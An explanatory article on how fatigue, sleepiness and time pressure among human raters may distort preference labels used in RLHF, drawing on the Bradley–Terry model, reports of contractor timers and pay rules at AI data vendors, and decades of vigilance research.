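# How rater fatigue and time pressure distort human preference data for training AI models

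## What is a preference label, and how can a rater's condition change it?

Companies first train AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text, and then train them further to give useful answers. For part of this further training, paid raters read a prompt and two answers to it, and choose the better answer. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and training on these labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters work for hours at a time, and they may be tired, short of sleep or rushing. Any of these might change which answer they choose, and a model trained on their choices might then learn something other than what makes an answer good.

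### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice the landlord must give. Answer A correctly says two months, in two sentences. Answer B gives the wrong period in five polished paragraphs. A rater who checks the lease will choose A, while a rater who skims may well choose B. Either way, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two answers and the winner. Some companies ask raters for more detail. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale from early work on Claude that ran from "A much better" to "B much better" and allowed no tie. He adds that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

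Developers then use many such rows to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, including answers that no rater has seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The team wrote that the resulting model reflects "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Some developers now skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels, but they still assume that a rater's choice reflects the quality of an answer.

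Before the method was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games. For each task, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. Judging two answers about a lease properly takes much longer, so raters can skip much more of the work.

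Human labels are no longer the only source of feedback. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Lambert also describes preference pairs that need no rater, such as a correct solution and an incorrect one. AI judges now make some of the comparisons too. People's choices still matter most where no program can check the answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision in such areas. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call preference data central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

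### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about the rater

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

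The formula has no term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three of its assumptions: there are no annotator effects, quality lies on a single scale, and preferences never run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states that the plain model treats all annotators as identical and equally noisy. The model therefore gives a choice made in the first ten minutes of a shift the same weight as one made in the sixth hour. Some versions give each rater a separate reliability, but if that reliability is fixed, they still ignore any change in the rater during the shift.

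In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) drop that assumption and let an answer's score depend on the rater's state at the time. A dataset is then an average over the states raters were in when they worked. Their main concern is distress from upsetting material, but the algebra would apply equally well to tiredness. They do not claim to have direct evidence that raters' states have altered the labels behind any particular model. Such evidence would be hard to get from existing datasets, which often include timestamps but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload.

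A second difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry model gives answers A and B equal scores if raters split evenly between them, whatever the reason for the split. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can arise in two ways. The comparison may be "hard because close", with two answers of about the same worth, or "hard because hidden", with a large difference that takes effort to find. The lease comparison is hidden, because one answer is plainly wrong but a rater has to read the lease to notice.

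### Fatigue, sleepiness and time pressure

People use "tired" for several conditions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, defines fatigue broadly as reduced performance from lost sleep, long waking hours, the body clock or workload. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition but also reports a distinction between sleepiness and mental fatigue. Sleepiness comes mainly from the body clock, lost sleep and time awake, while mental fatigue comes mainly from time on task and the demands of the work. A rater can therefore start work sleepy after four hours of sleep, or sleep well and still be mentally fatigued by noon.

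The two do mix. The same review notes that dull work offers little stimulation and can bring out existing sleepiness. An experiment can still partly separate them. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) gave firefighters, police officers and soldiers three computer tasks that tested memory, self-restraint and multitasking. In one study, 40 people did easy and hard versions. The hard version lowered performance and raised reported workload and fatigue. In the other, 27 people did the tasks before bedtime and again after about two hours of sleep. This mostly raised drowsiness and mind wandering, with smaller effects on performance that varied by task.

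The researchers only partly separated fatigue from sleepiness, because they varied difficulty, not hours worked, and their fatigue score included the questions about drowsiness. However, *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, a meta-analysis of shift work, also supports the distinction. It found strong evidence that the body clock and accumulated sleep pressure affect sleepiness, but only limited evidence that time on duty adds to it. Asking raters how sleepy they feel may therefore miss much of what a long session does to them.

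Time pressure differs from both because it is a property of the task, not the person. A deadline, a quota or pay per item can hurry someone who is fully rested. The aviation definition treats time constraints as part of workload, one possible cause of fatigue. For preference labels, it is better to separate time pressure from fatigue because the remedies differ. A break may help a fatigued rater but won't help a rested one who has 90 seconds to check a lease.

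All of this evidence comes from pilots, shift workers and laboratory volunteers. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies fatigue or time limits among preference raters and measures the effect on a trained model, so applying the evidence to people who compare chatbot answers is an inference.

### Random error, bias and honest disagreement

When a label looks wrong, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

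The rater may have made a random error, which has no consistent direction and might not happen again on a second try. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both, 136 (about 20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. The dataset doesn't show whether tiredness contributed. Training can still work with a good deal of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels and the expected learning trend still held.

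A biased rater leans one way over many comparisons, for example by repeatedly choosing the longer answer or favouring the left side of the screen. Data that seem merely noisy can also be biased. In a second dataset, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores is a correlation across people, so it does not prove that carelessness makes anyone lenient, but nobody should assume that inconsistent raters scatter evenly around the truth.

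Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Even if both are alert and have plenty of time, they may choose differently because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four raters with university degrees judged each comparison, and average agreement was 67%. An unknown part of the other 33% is difference of opinion, so that figure isn't a measure of fatigue or sloppiness alone.

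A repeat item, which shows a rater the same comparison a second time, helps distinguish random error from honest opinion. A label caused by random error tends to change on the second showing, while one that reflects an honest opinion tends to stay the same. But a steady bias also produces the same label twice, so a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass every repeat item and look just like one who sincerely values thoroughness. Telling these two raters apart requires a check item, which has a known right answer, or a pair in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

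### A model of the rater with four kinds of error

It helps to write these possibilities into one formula. Let Δr be the difference in quality between answers A and B, and Δc the difference in some shortcut cue, such as length or a confident tone. Then

P(A chosen) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) · σ(k·Δr + b + w·Δc)

Each of the other four letters stands for something that can go wrong:

- **Lapse (ε)** is the share of comparisons that the rater answers without regard to their content. Half of these go to A by luck, hence ε/2.
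- **Sensitivity (k)** is how strongly the choice follows the real difference in quality. At k = 0 the quality of the answers makes no difference.
- **Side bias (b)** is a pull towards one position on the screen, whatever the answer there contains.
- **Cue weight (w)** is how much the rater relies on the shortcut cue.

With ε, b and w at zero and k at one, the formula is plain Bradley–Terry again.

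Each part of the formula has appeared in earlier work. Psychologists who study perception have long added a lapse rate to their curves because people sometimes get even the easiest items wrong, and *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* warns that leaving it out distorts estimates of sensitivity. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a lapse rate into their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance of a random response, because people still make some errors even when one option is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they never explained where the 10% came from, and it estimates the rate from data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, simulates imperfect raters by combining a sensitivity parameter with a rate of mistakes. The published formula most similar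 to the whole of this one is Xing's, which multiplies the quality difference by the rater's attention and adds one term for the effects of order, habit and eye-catching features. Splitting that term into b and w is useful because a developer can cancel side bias by swapping the answers' positions, but swapping does not remove the effect of an answer's length.

The formula is a convenient way to separate four errors, but it doesn't explain fatigue. No one has measured how fast ε rises or k falls over a rater's working day, and a single cause may well change several terms at once. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which stronger incentives both lower the lapse rate and raise sensitivity. The formula also assumes that lapses split evenly between the two options, which is a simplification, since a rater who has stopped reading may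 click on the left every time. Lapses are usually explained as inattention, but *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that some are deliberate tries at the other option.

Suppose that in the lease example, the short, correct answer A is better by Δr = 1 and an attentive rater has k = 2. The table gives the chance that the rater chooses A when one thing goes wrong at a time. The last column repeats the calculation for a pair of answers that is much easier to compare.

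| Rater | Better answer chosen, Δr = 1 | Better answer chosen, Δr = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive (k = 2, no other error) | 88% | over 99% |
| Lapse rate of 0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| Sensitivity halved (k = 1) | 73% | 98% |
| Side bias against A (b = −1) | 73% | over 99% |
| Cue favours the worse answer (w·Δc = −1.5) | 62% | over 99% |

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they suggest that very easy check items will catch only some problems. A rater who lapses will still get one in ten wrong and be exposed, while a rater who has become less sensitive or who relies on length will mostly pass.

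In every row of the table, the better answer still wins more often than not, so a majority of enough independent raters would choose it. Errors in combination can reverse this. If sensitivity halves while the pull of the longer answer stays the same, the sum inside the brackets becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the chance of choosing the better answer drops to 38%, so adding raters in the same condition would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

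A developer may be unable to tell from the labels alone which error is at work. Xing proves more generally that choice data alone cannot separate quality, attention and habit. In the lease example, a rater with k = 2 and a pull of −1.5 towards the longer answer chooses correctly 62% of the time, and so does a rater with no such pull whose sensitivity has fallen to 0.5. If the developer then cuts both answers to the same length but keeps their facts the same, the first rater should go back up to 88% and the second should stay at 62%.

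## How much time and rest do the people who rate AI answers get?

How tired or rushed raters are depends on how their employers time, pay for and schedule the work, and AI laboratories publish little about this. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, a trade union and anonymous raters, and it mainly concerns the companies that supply raters to the laboratories. Vendors such as Appen, Telus and GlobalLogic employ people to work on Google's products, while platforms such as Outlier and Mercor hire freelancers project by project.

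### From a few seconds to many minutes

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips and described each task to them in only one or two sentences. One set of robot experiments used 700 comparisons per task, which would take 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. The longest experiment needed about five hours of human time. If contractors marked two clips as impossible to compare, the researchers dropped the pair.

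Rating chatbot answers involves more work than comparing clips. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents and a worker's account to describe how OpenAI's contractors review ChatGPT's replies. The contractors read a real user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. If there were only two answers of 400 words each, reading both once at 240 words a minute, a fairly typical speed, would take 3 minutes 20 seconds, about fifty times as long as comparing two clips. That doesn't include reading the prompt, writing the critique or checking facts, which in the lease example would mean opening the lease.

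### Timers on Google's projects

In July 2023, Bloomberg published *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which drew on internal documents and interviews with six people then working under Google contracts. The documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Workers without specialist knowledge had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, warned in a letter to Congress that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

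The written guidelines, like the deadline, discouraged checking. Raters could look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One worked example treated a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film as a minor flaw. A rater with plenty of time could have followed these guidelines and still missed an error, so the deadline alone can't explain any errors in the labels.

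Google disputed Stackhouse's claim that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. It also said that some raters were judging tone or presentation, not accuracy, and that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". It said its suppliers set hours and tasks. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture, another supplier, declined to discuss client work. Google's point about tone is fair, since three minutes may be plenty to judge whether a short answer sounds polite, but it doesn't apply to checking medication doses.

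Later reports concern GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose raters work on Google's AI. The Guardian reported in 2025 that one rater's timer had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, and WIRED reported five-minute timers the same year. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) reported for The Nation that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, told at least one team that its workload would grow, and expected content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine, and Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

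The table applies the two 400-word answers from the calculation above to each of these limits.

| Limit per task | Where it comes from | Time left after one reading of 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Documents seen by Bloomberg (Alba, 2023) | None (20 seconds short) |
| 5 minutes | WIRED, 2025 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 15 minutes | The Guardian, 2025, after the cut | 11 minutes 40 seconds |
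| 30 minutes | The Guardian, 2025, before the cut | 26 minutes 40 seconds |

The last column is only an illustration, because the real tasks varied and some were probably much shorter than 800 words. On an 800-word task, a three-minute limit would force a rater to skim, and a five-minute limit would leave time for perhaps one quick search.

### When the pay stops before the task ends

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of raters, which would show how common such limits are. The nearest substitute is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July of that year, 160 US data workers filled in the survey, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

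Of the 160, 69% had to meet "average estimated times", targets for how long a task should take. More than half of these people, or at least a third of the whole sample, felt the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short, and 33% did so every week. Skipping a task avoids a hasty answer, but it may also keep the longest comparisons out of a dataset or leave them to raters who are willing to rush.

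Pay rules can turn a time target into a hard limit. A Telus worker who reviewed videos told the researchers that someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate several Telus workers reported, that rater would earn $7 for each hour worked. A former Outlier worker described essay-length answers with an expected turnaround of five minutes, and other tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Another worker, hired through the staffing firm Digitive to check facts on Google projects, had five minutes per task all day. A colleague at Digitive recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

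The survey's percentages describe its 160 respondents, not the workforce as a whole. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. The form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed helping worker organisations "build worker power" as one aim. People with grievances were probably more likely to reply. Respondents worked for 28 vendors in jobs ranging from rating search results to moderating content, and an unknown share compared chatbot answers. The interviews are still good evidence that these timers and pay rules exist at the vendors named.

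Some raters don't describe this kind of time pressure. In February 2025, Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer, Partika, who rated chatbot answers for Outlier whenever it suited her, mostly in 30-minute blocks. She earned about $17 to $20 an hour on most projects and called the income "incredibly helpful". Outlier runs many projects at once, so her account and the complaints about expiring tasks can both be accurate.

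### Waiting, odd hours and lost sleep

Respondents to the union survey worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 55% had at least one other job. Two-thirds spent three or more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this waiting. A rater may therefore have been at a screen for hours before the first comparison of the day but still appear rested in a log of completed tasks.

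These weekly totals don't show how long anyone works without a break. Many respondents valued remote work because it let them rest when they needed to and fit the work around illness or children. But remote work can also mean working at night. Krista Pawloski, who takes jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said that well-paid tasks sometimes appeared in the small hours, and that she and others left their computers on and started at 3 am. According to Alba, Appen was emailing its raters in 2023 to offer bonuses for working longer hours on AI products.

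By 2026 AI companies were also hiring lawyers, scientists and writers to write and grade answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that their pay reaches $150 an hour or more, but they often can't predict when they will have work. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) reproduces a scene from a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, for which Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers. A company announced new work at 7 pm. One worker asked on the chat channel how long the tasks would last, and another wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, and the workers began to swap tips for staying awake.

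A writer with the pseudonym Katya went through something similar at Mercor. Her story appears in Chinese in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), which seems to be a translation of Dzieza's feature and so should not count as an independent source. On Katya's first project, each task took several hours rather than five minutes. The project paused after two days and then ended without warning. Mercor offered her another at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes later. The job was to judge conversations between a chatbot and real users for qualities such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Having just lost one project, she accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

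Katya's account comes closest of these to describing someone rating chatbot answers while badly in need of sleep. It is one person's recollection, and nobody has compared her last ratings of that night with her first.

### Monitoring

Many raters work under software that records what they do. Mercor requires its contractors to install a time tracker that lets it confirm they work during the hours they bill, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which appears to reprint a Wall Street Journal article. In a Longreads excerpt from his feature, Dzieza writes that good earnings depend partly on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". In the union survey, only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point. Raters who don't know the minimum acceptable speed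 have a reason to hurry even without a timer.

The most detailed claims about monitoring are in dispute. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI, the company that runs Outlier, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow each worker and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale AI rejected the allegations the day after noyb's announcement. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that regulators have not found any wrongdoing, and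 that the company says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them.

If the description of the file is accurate, Scale AI could already work out when a rater started, paused and sped up, which published datasets usually omit.

### Raters who let AI do the rating

A rater who is short of time or energy can also have a chatbot make the comparison. The label then reflects the chatbot's choice and tendencies, although the developer paid for a person's judgment.

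In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had fired several of them for using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor claimed that "tons" of people had been caught. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Nobody can say how many go unnoticed. Reviewers must rely on signs such as repetitive wording, because the internal rules forbid AI detection tools as unreliable.

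The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost," and added that the work had brought no joy. That could describe tiredness or boredom, but the contractor did not blame a deadline. According to the report, reviewers treat very fast work as a sign that someone has used AI.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, told More Perfect Union in August 2025 that raters on a Google project were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of doing their own research. He said the aim was to collect as many data points as possible, and that a rater could then "be done in five minutes". AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote the interview in their report. If Lauzon is right, these raters were instructed to use Google's model to help grade Google's AI.

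Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and felt guilty about the job. The contractor sometimes paid "zero attention" and chose at random, and at other times chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. In the formula from the previous section, a random choice is a lapse, while choosing the worst answer on purpose amounts to a negative sensitivity k. Longer breaks and time limits would do little to prevent either, because this rater had enough time to choose well but decided not to.

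## What happens to attention during a long session?

Even raters who mean to read carefully, unlike the contractor who chose answers at random, may find after an hour that they have stopped taking in the words. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War, mostly by asking people to watch or listen for rare signals. The experiments described here did not involve preference raters, and comparing two answers differs enough from watching a screen that not all the findings carry over.

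### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and they missed more submarines as each watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes the test he built in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip. Some observers did this for two hours.

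Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies vigilance research to tank crews. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. The same review reports that in many later experiments detection stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the fall came in the first 15. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the same curve, steep at first and then flatter. If preference work followed that curve, a developer who compared a rater's third and sixth hours would miss nearly all of the change.

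### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A fall in detections can have different causes, which psychologists separate using signal detection theory. The theory counts the times a person reports a signal that isn't there, as well as the signals they detect.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 contain a serious factual error. The reviewer flags 84 of the 100 bad answers, a hit rate of 84%, and also flags 144 of the 900 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 16%. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Bad answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an answer when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

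d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the reviewer tells bad answers from sound ones. c gives the position of the criterion, and a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything. Here H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, so z(H) is about 1 and z(F) about −1, which makes d′ about 2 and c 0.

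Now suppose that an hour later the reviewer catches only 69 bad answers in every 100. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| The reviewer discriminates less well | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| The reviewer is more reluctant to flag | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The reviewer takes in nothing from 18% of answers and flags none of them | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

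In the last row, the reviewer judges the other 82% of answers as well as before, yet the formulas give a lower d′ and a more cautious criterion. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn that stretches of inattention are hard to tell apart from a real drop in sensitivity combined with a real shift in criterion.

An analyst could use the false-alarm column to tell poorer discrimination from reluctance, but in many vigilance experiments people make almost no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a rate that starts near zero cannot fall further when someone becomes more cautious. If the reviewer raised no false alarms in either hour, the analyst would have to put the same small number into the d′ formula both times. The drop from 84 to 69 hits would then appear as a loss of 0.5 in d′, even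 if the reviewer had only become more reluctant.

### Do people get worse at telling signals apart?

The argument over these causes began in 1963, when two pairs of researchers published opposite answers. Klein and Feltmate recount that Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became more cautious but their d′ did not fall. J. F. Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that d′ fell, even in a forced choice, where people must pick one of the options and reluctance to respond can't matter. Raters who compare two answers also make a forced choice, so this result is more worrying for preference data, although inattention could have caused some of the fall. Broadbent and Gregory's result is weakened by the fact that hits did not decline in their study, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain.

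One difference between the studies was pace. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. In 1965 Mackworth tested this with flashes of light and found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. But that same year, Broadbent and Gregory showed a flash every 3.5 seconds and again found no fall in d′.

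Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that d′ declines only when events come fast and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the usual one. d′ fell only in the second task, which relies on memory, and only at 30 sounds a minute, not at 15. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that the decline was not confined to fast tasks that rely on memory. Across 138 experimental conditions, d′ and similar measures usually fell, with an average standardised effect of 0.71.

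In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss came from low false-alarm rates. They asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in names of other animals as lures, which were as common as the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, people had become more cautious but their d′ had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings* (2017), saying that it overlooks large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

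A newer method avoids some of these problems by varying how obvious the signal is. A person whose attention has lapsed will miss even the most obvious signals, while a person who discriminates poorly will mainly get the borderline ones wrong. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of all three causes: more reluctance to report a signal, more lapses of attention and poorer discrimination. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) had 356 people judge the gap between two small marks 40 times a minute, against moving visual noise intended to provoke a loss of discrimination. They again found more reluctance and more lapses, but decisive evidence against poorer discrimination. They also reanalysed an earlier study and attributed its apparent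 loss of discrimination to a badly specified model.

Another experiment comes a little closer to what raters do, because it required a choice for every image. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) showed people a stream of images and asked them to call each one short or long. Over time people became less willing to answer "long", which was correct for only 10% of the images, and they more often failed to answer. The researchers detected no change in d′.

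Not every recent result agrees. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that, during an 18-minute task, d′ fell sharply among people who received no feedback (standardised effect 1.09) and less among people who did (0.40). Because d′ was calculated from hits and false alarms, lapses may account for part of the fall, as in the last row of the table. Klein and Feltmate think a loss of discrimination should not be ruled out for every vigilance task. Still, the evidence for reluctance and lapses is now much firmer.

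### Why attention declines

The most common explanation is that the work uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. If that is right, attention should decline faster when the work is harder and recover with rest, but making the work more interesting should not refill the supply. Vigilance tasks tire people more than they appear to. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which self-reported fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a habitual response when a particular item appeared. Their success rate fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of a demanding version but stayed at about 65% in an easy one.

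A second explanation is that the work is monotonous, so people get bored and their minds wander. If so, more varied or interesting material should help even if it is harder, and a short interruption might help nearly as much as a long rest because both provide a change. The evidence on harder tasks is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays and their performance began to decline almost at once.

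A third account, the opportunity-cost view, attributes the decline to a change in priorities. People keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, and they give it less attention as its appeal fades. On this view no mental resource has run out, so money or interest should restore performance without rest. A break would help only if it made the alternatives less appealing relative to the task, for example by letting people answer the messages that were tempting them away.

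Several results support the third account, or at least count against simple depletion. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, keeping people motivated throughout could remove the decline. This worked most reliably when they stood to lose a large reward and had already done the task for ten minutes. Results were mixed for people new to the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, discuss two other studies, *Inattention over time-on-task* and *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. In these, greater motivation and interest slowed the rise in mind wandering and in the use of other media, and performance fell less.

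In Norman Mackworth's own experiment, some observers also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Shalev reports that their performance then rose sharply, though they had not rested. The call both encouraged them and broke the monotony, so the result fits both the second and the third accounts. Mackworth also told another group to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this instruction had no effect.

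Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains why attention declines over time and that several causes probably interact. Rann and Almor (2025) reach a similar view in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, based on two experiments in which people detected targets while doing a driving task. It is therefore unclear whether a tired preference rater needs rest, more varied prompts or stronger motivation.

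### From watching a clock to comparing answers

The three causes of missed signals have rough equivalents in the formula for raters. Discrimination, d′, corresponds to sensitivity (k). In signal detection theory, a person who sees a signal and a non-signal side by side picks the signal with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If d′ falls from 2 to 1, that chance falls from 92% to 76%. Halving k in the Bradley–Terry model has almost the same effect. If k·Δr falls from 2.4 to 1.2, the chance falls from 92% to 77%.

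The criterion corresponds to side bias (b). If the rating form has a default such as "no problems found", the criterion corresponds instead to a growing tendency to leave that default in place. Inattention corresponds to the lapse rate (ε). Unlike an inattentive radar observer, who does nothing, an inattentive rater has to click on something to reach the next task, so each lapse adds a label to the dataset.

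The first difference between vigilance tasks and preference rating concerns the criterion, which is how readily people report a signal. People in vigilance tasks seem to become more reluctant to report signals partly because they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe the psychologist A. Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which suggests that observers start out expecting too many signals and then report fewer as they learn the true rate. If a developer randomises the positions of the two answers, the better one is on the left about half the time, so raters have no similar imbalance to learn. This growing reluctance is the most consistent finding in vigilance research, but it gives little reason to expect side bias to grow during a session. Raters may still drift towards one side out of habit, but that would need its own evidence.

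Rating also differs from Mackworth's clock test in pace. A skipped step on the clock was gone in a second, but two chatbot answers stay on the screen, so a rater whose mind wanders can reread them. In 1971 Broadbent concluded that detections don't decline at all when signals remain in view. A rater who works without a timer may therefore slow down when tired but still choose well.

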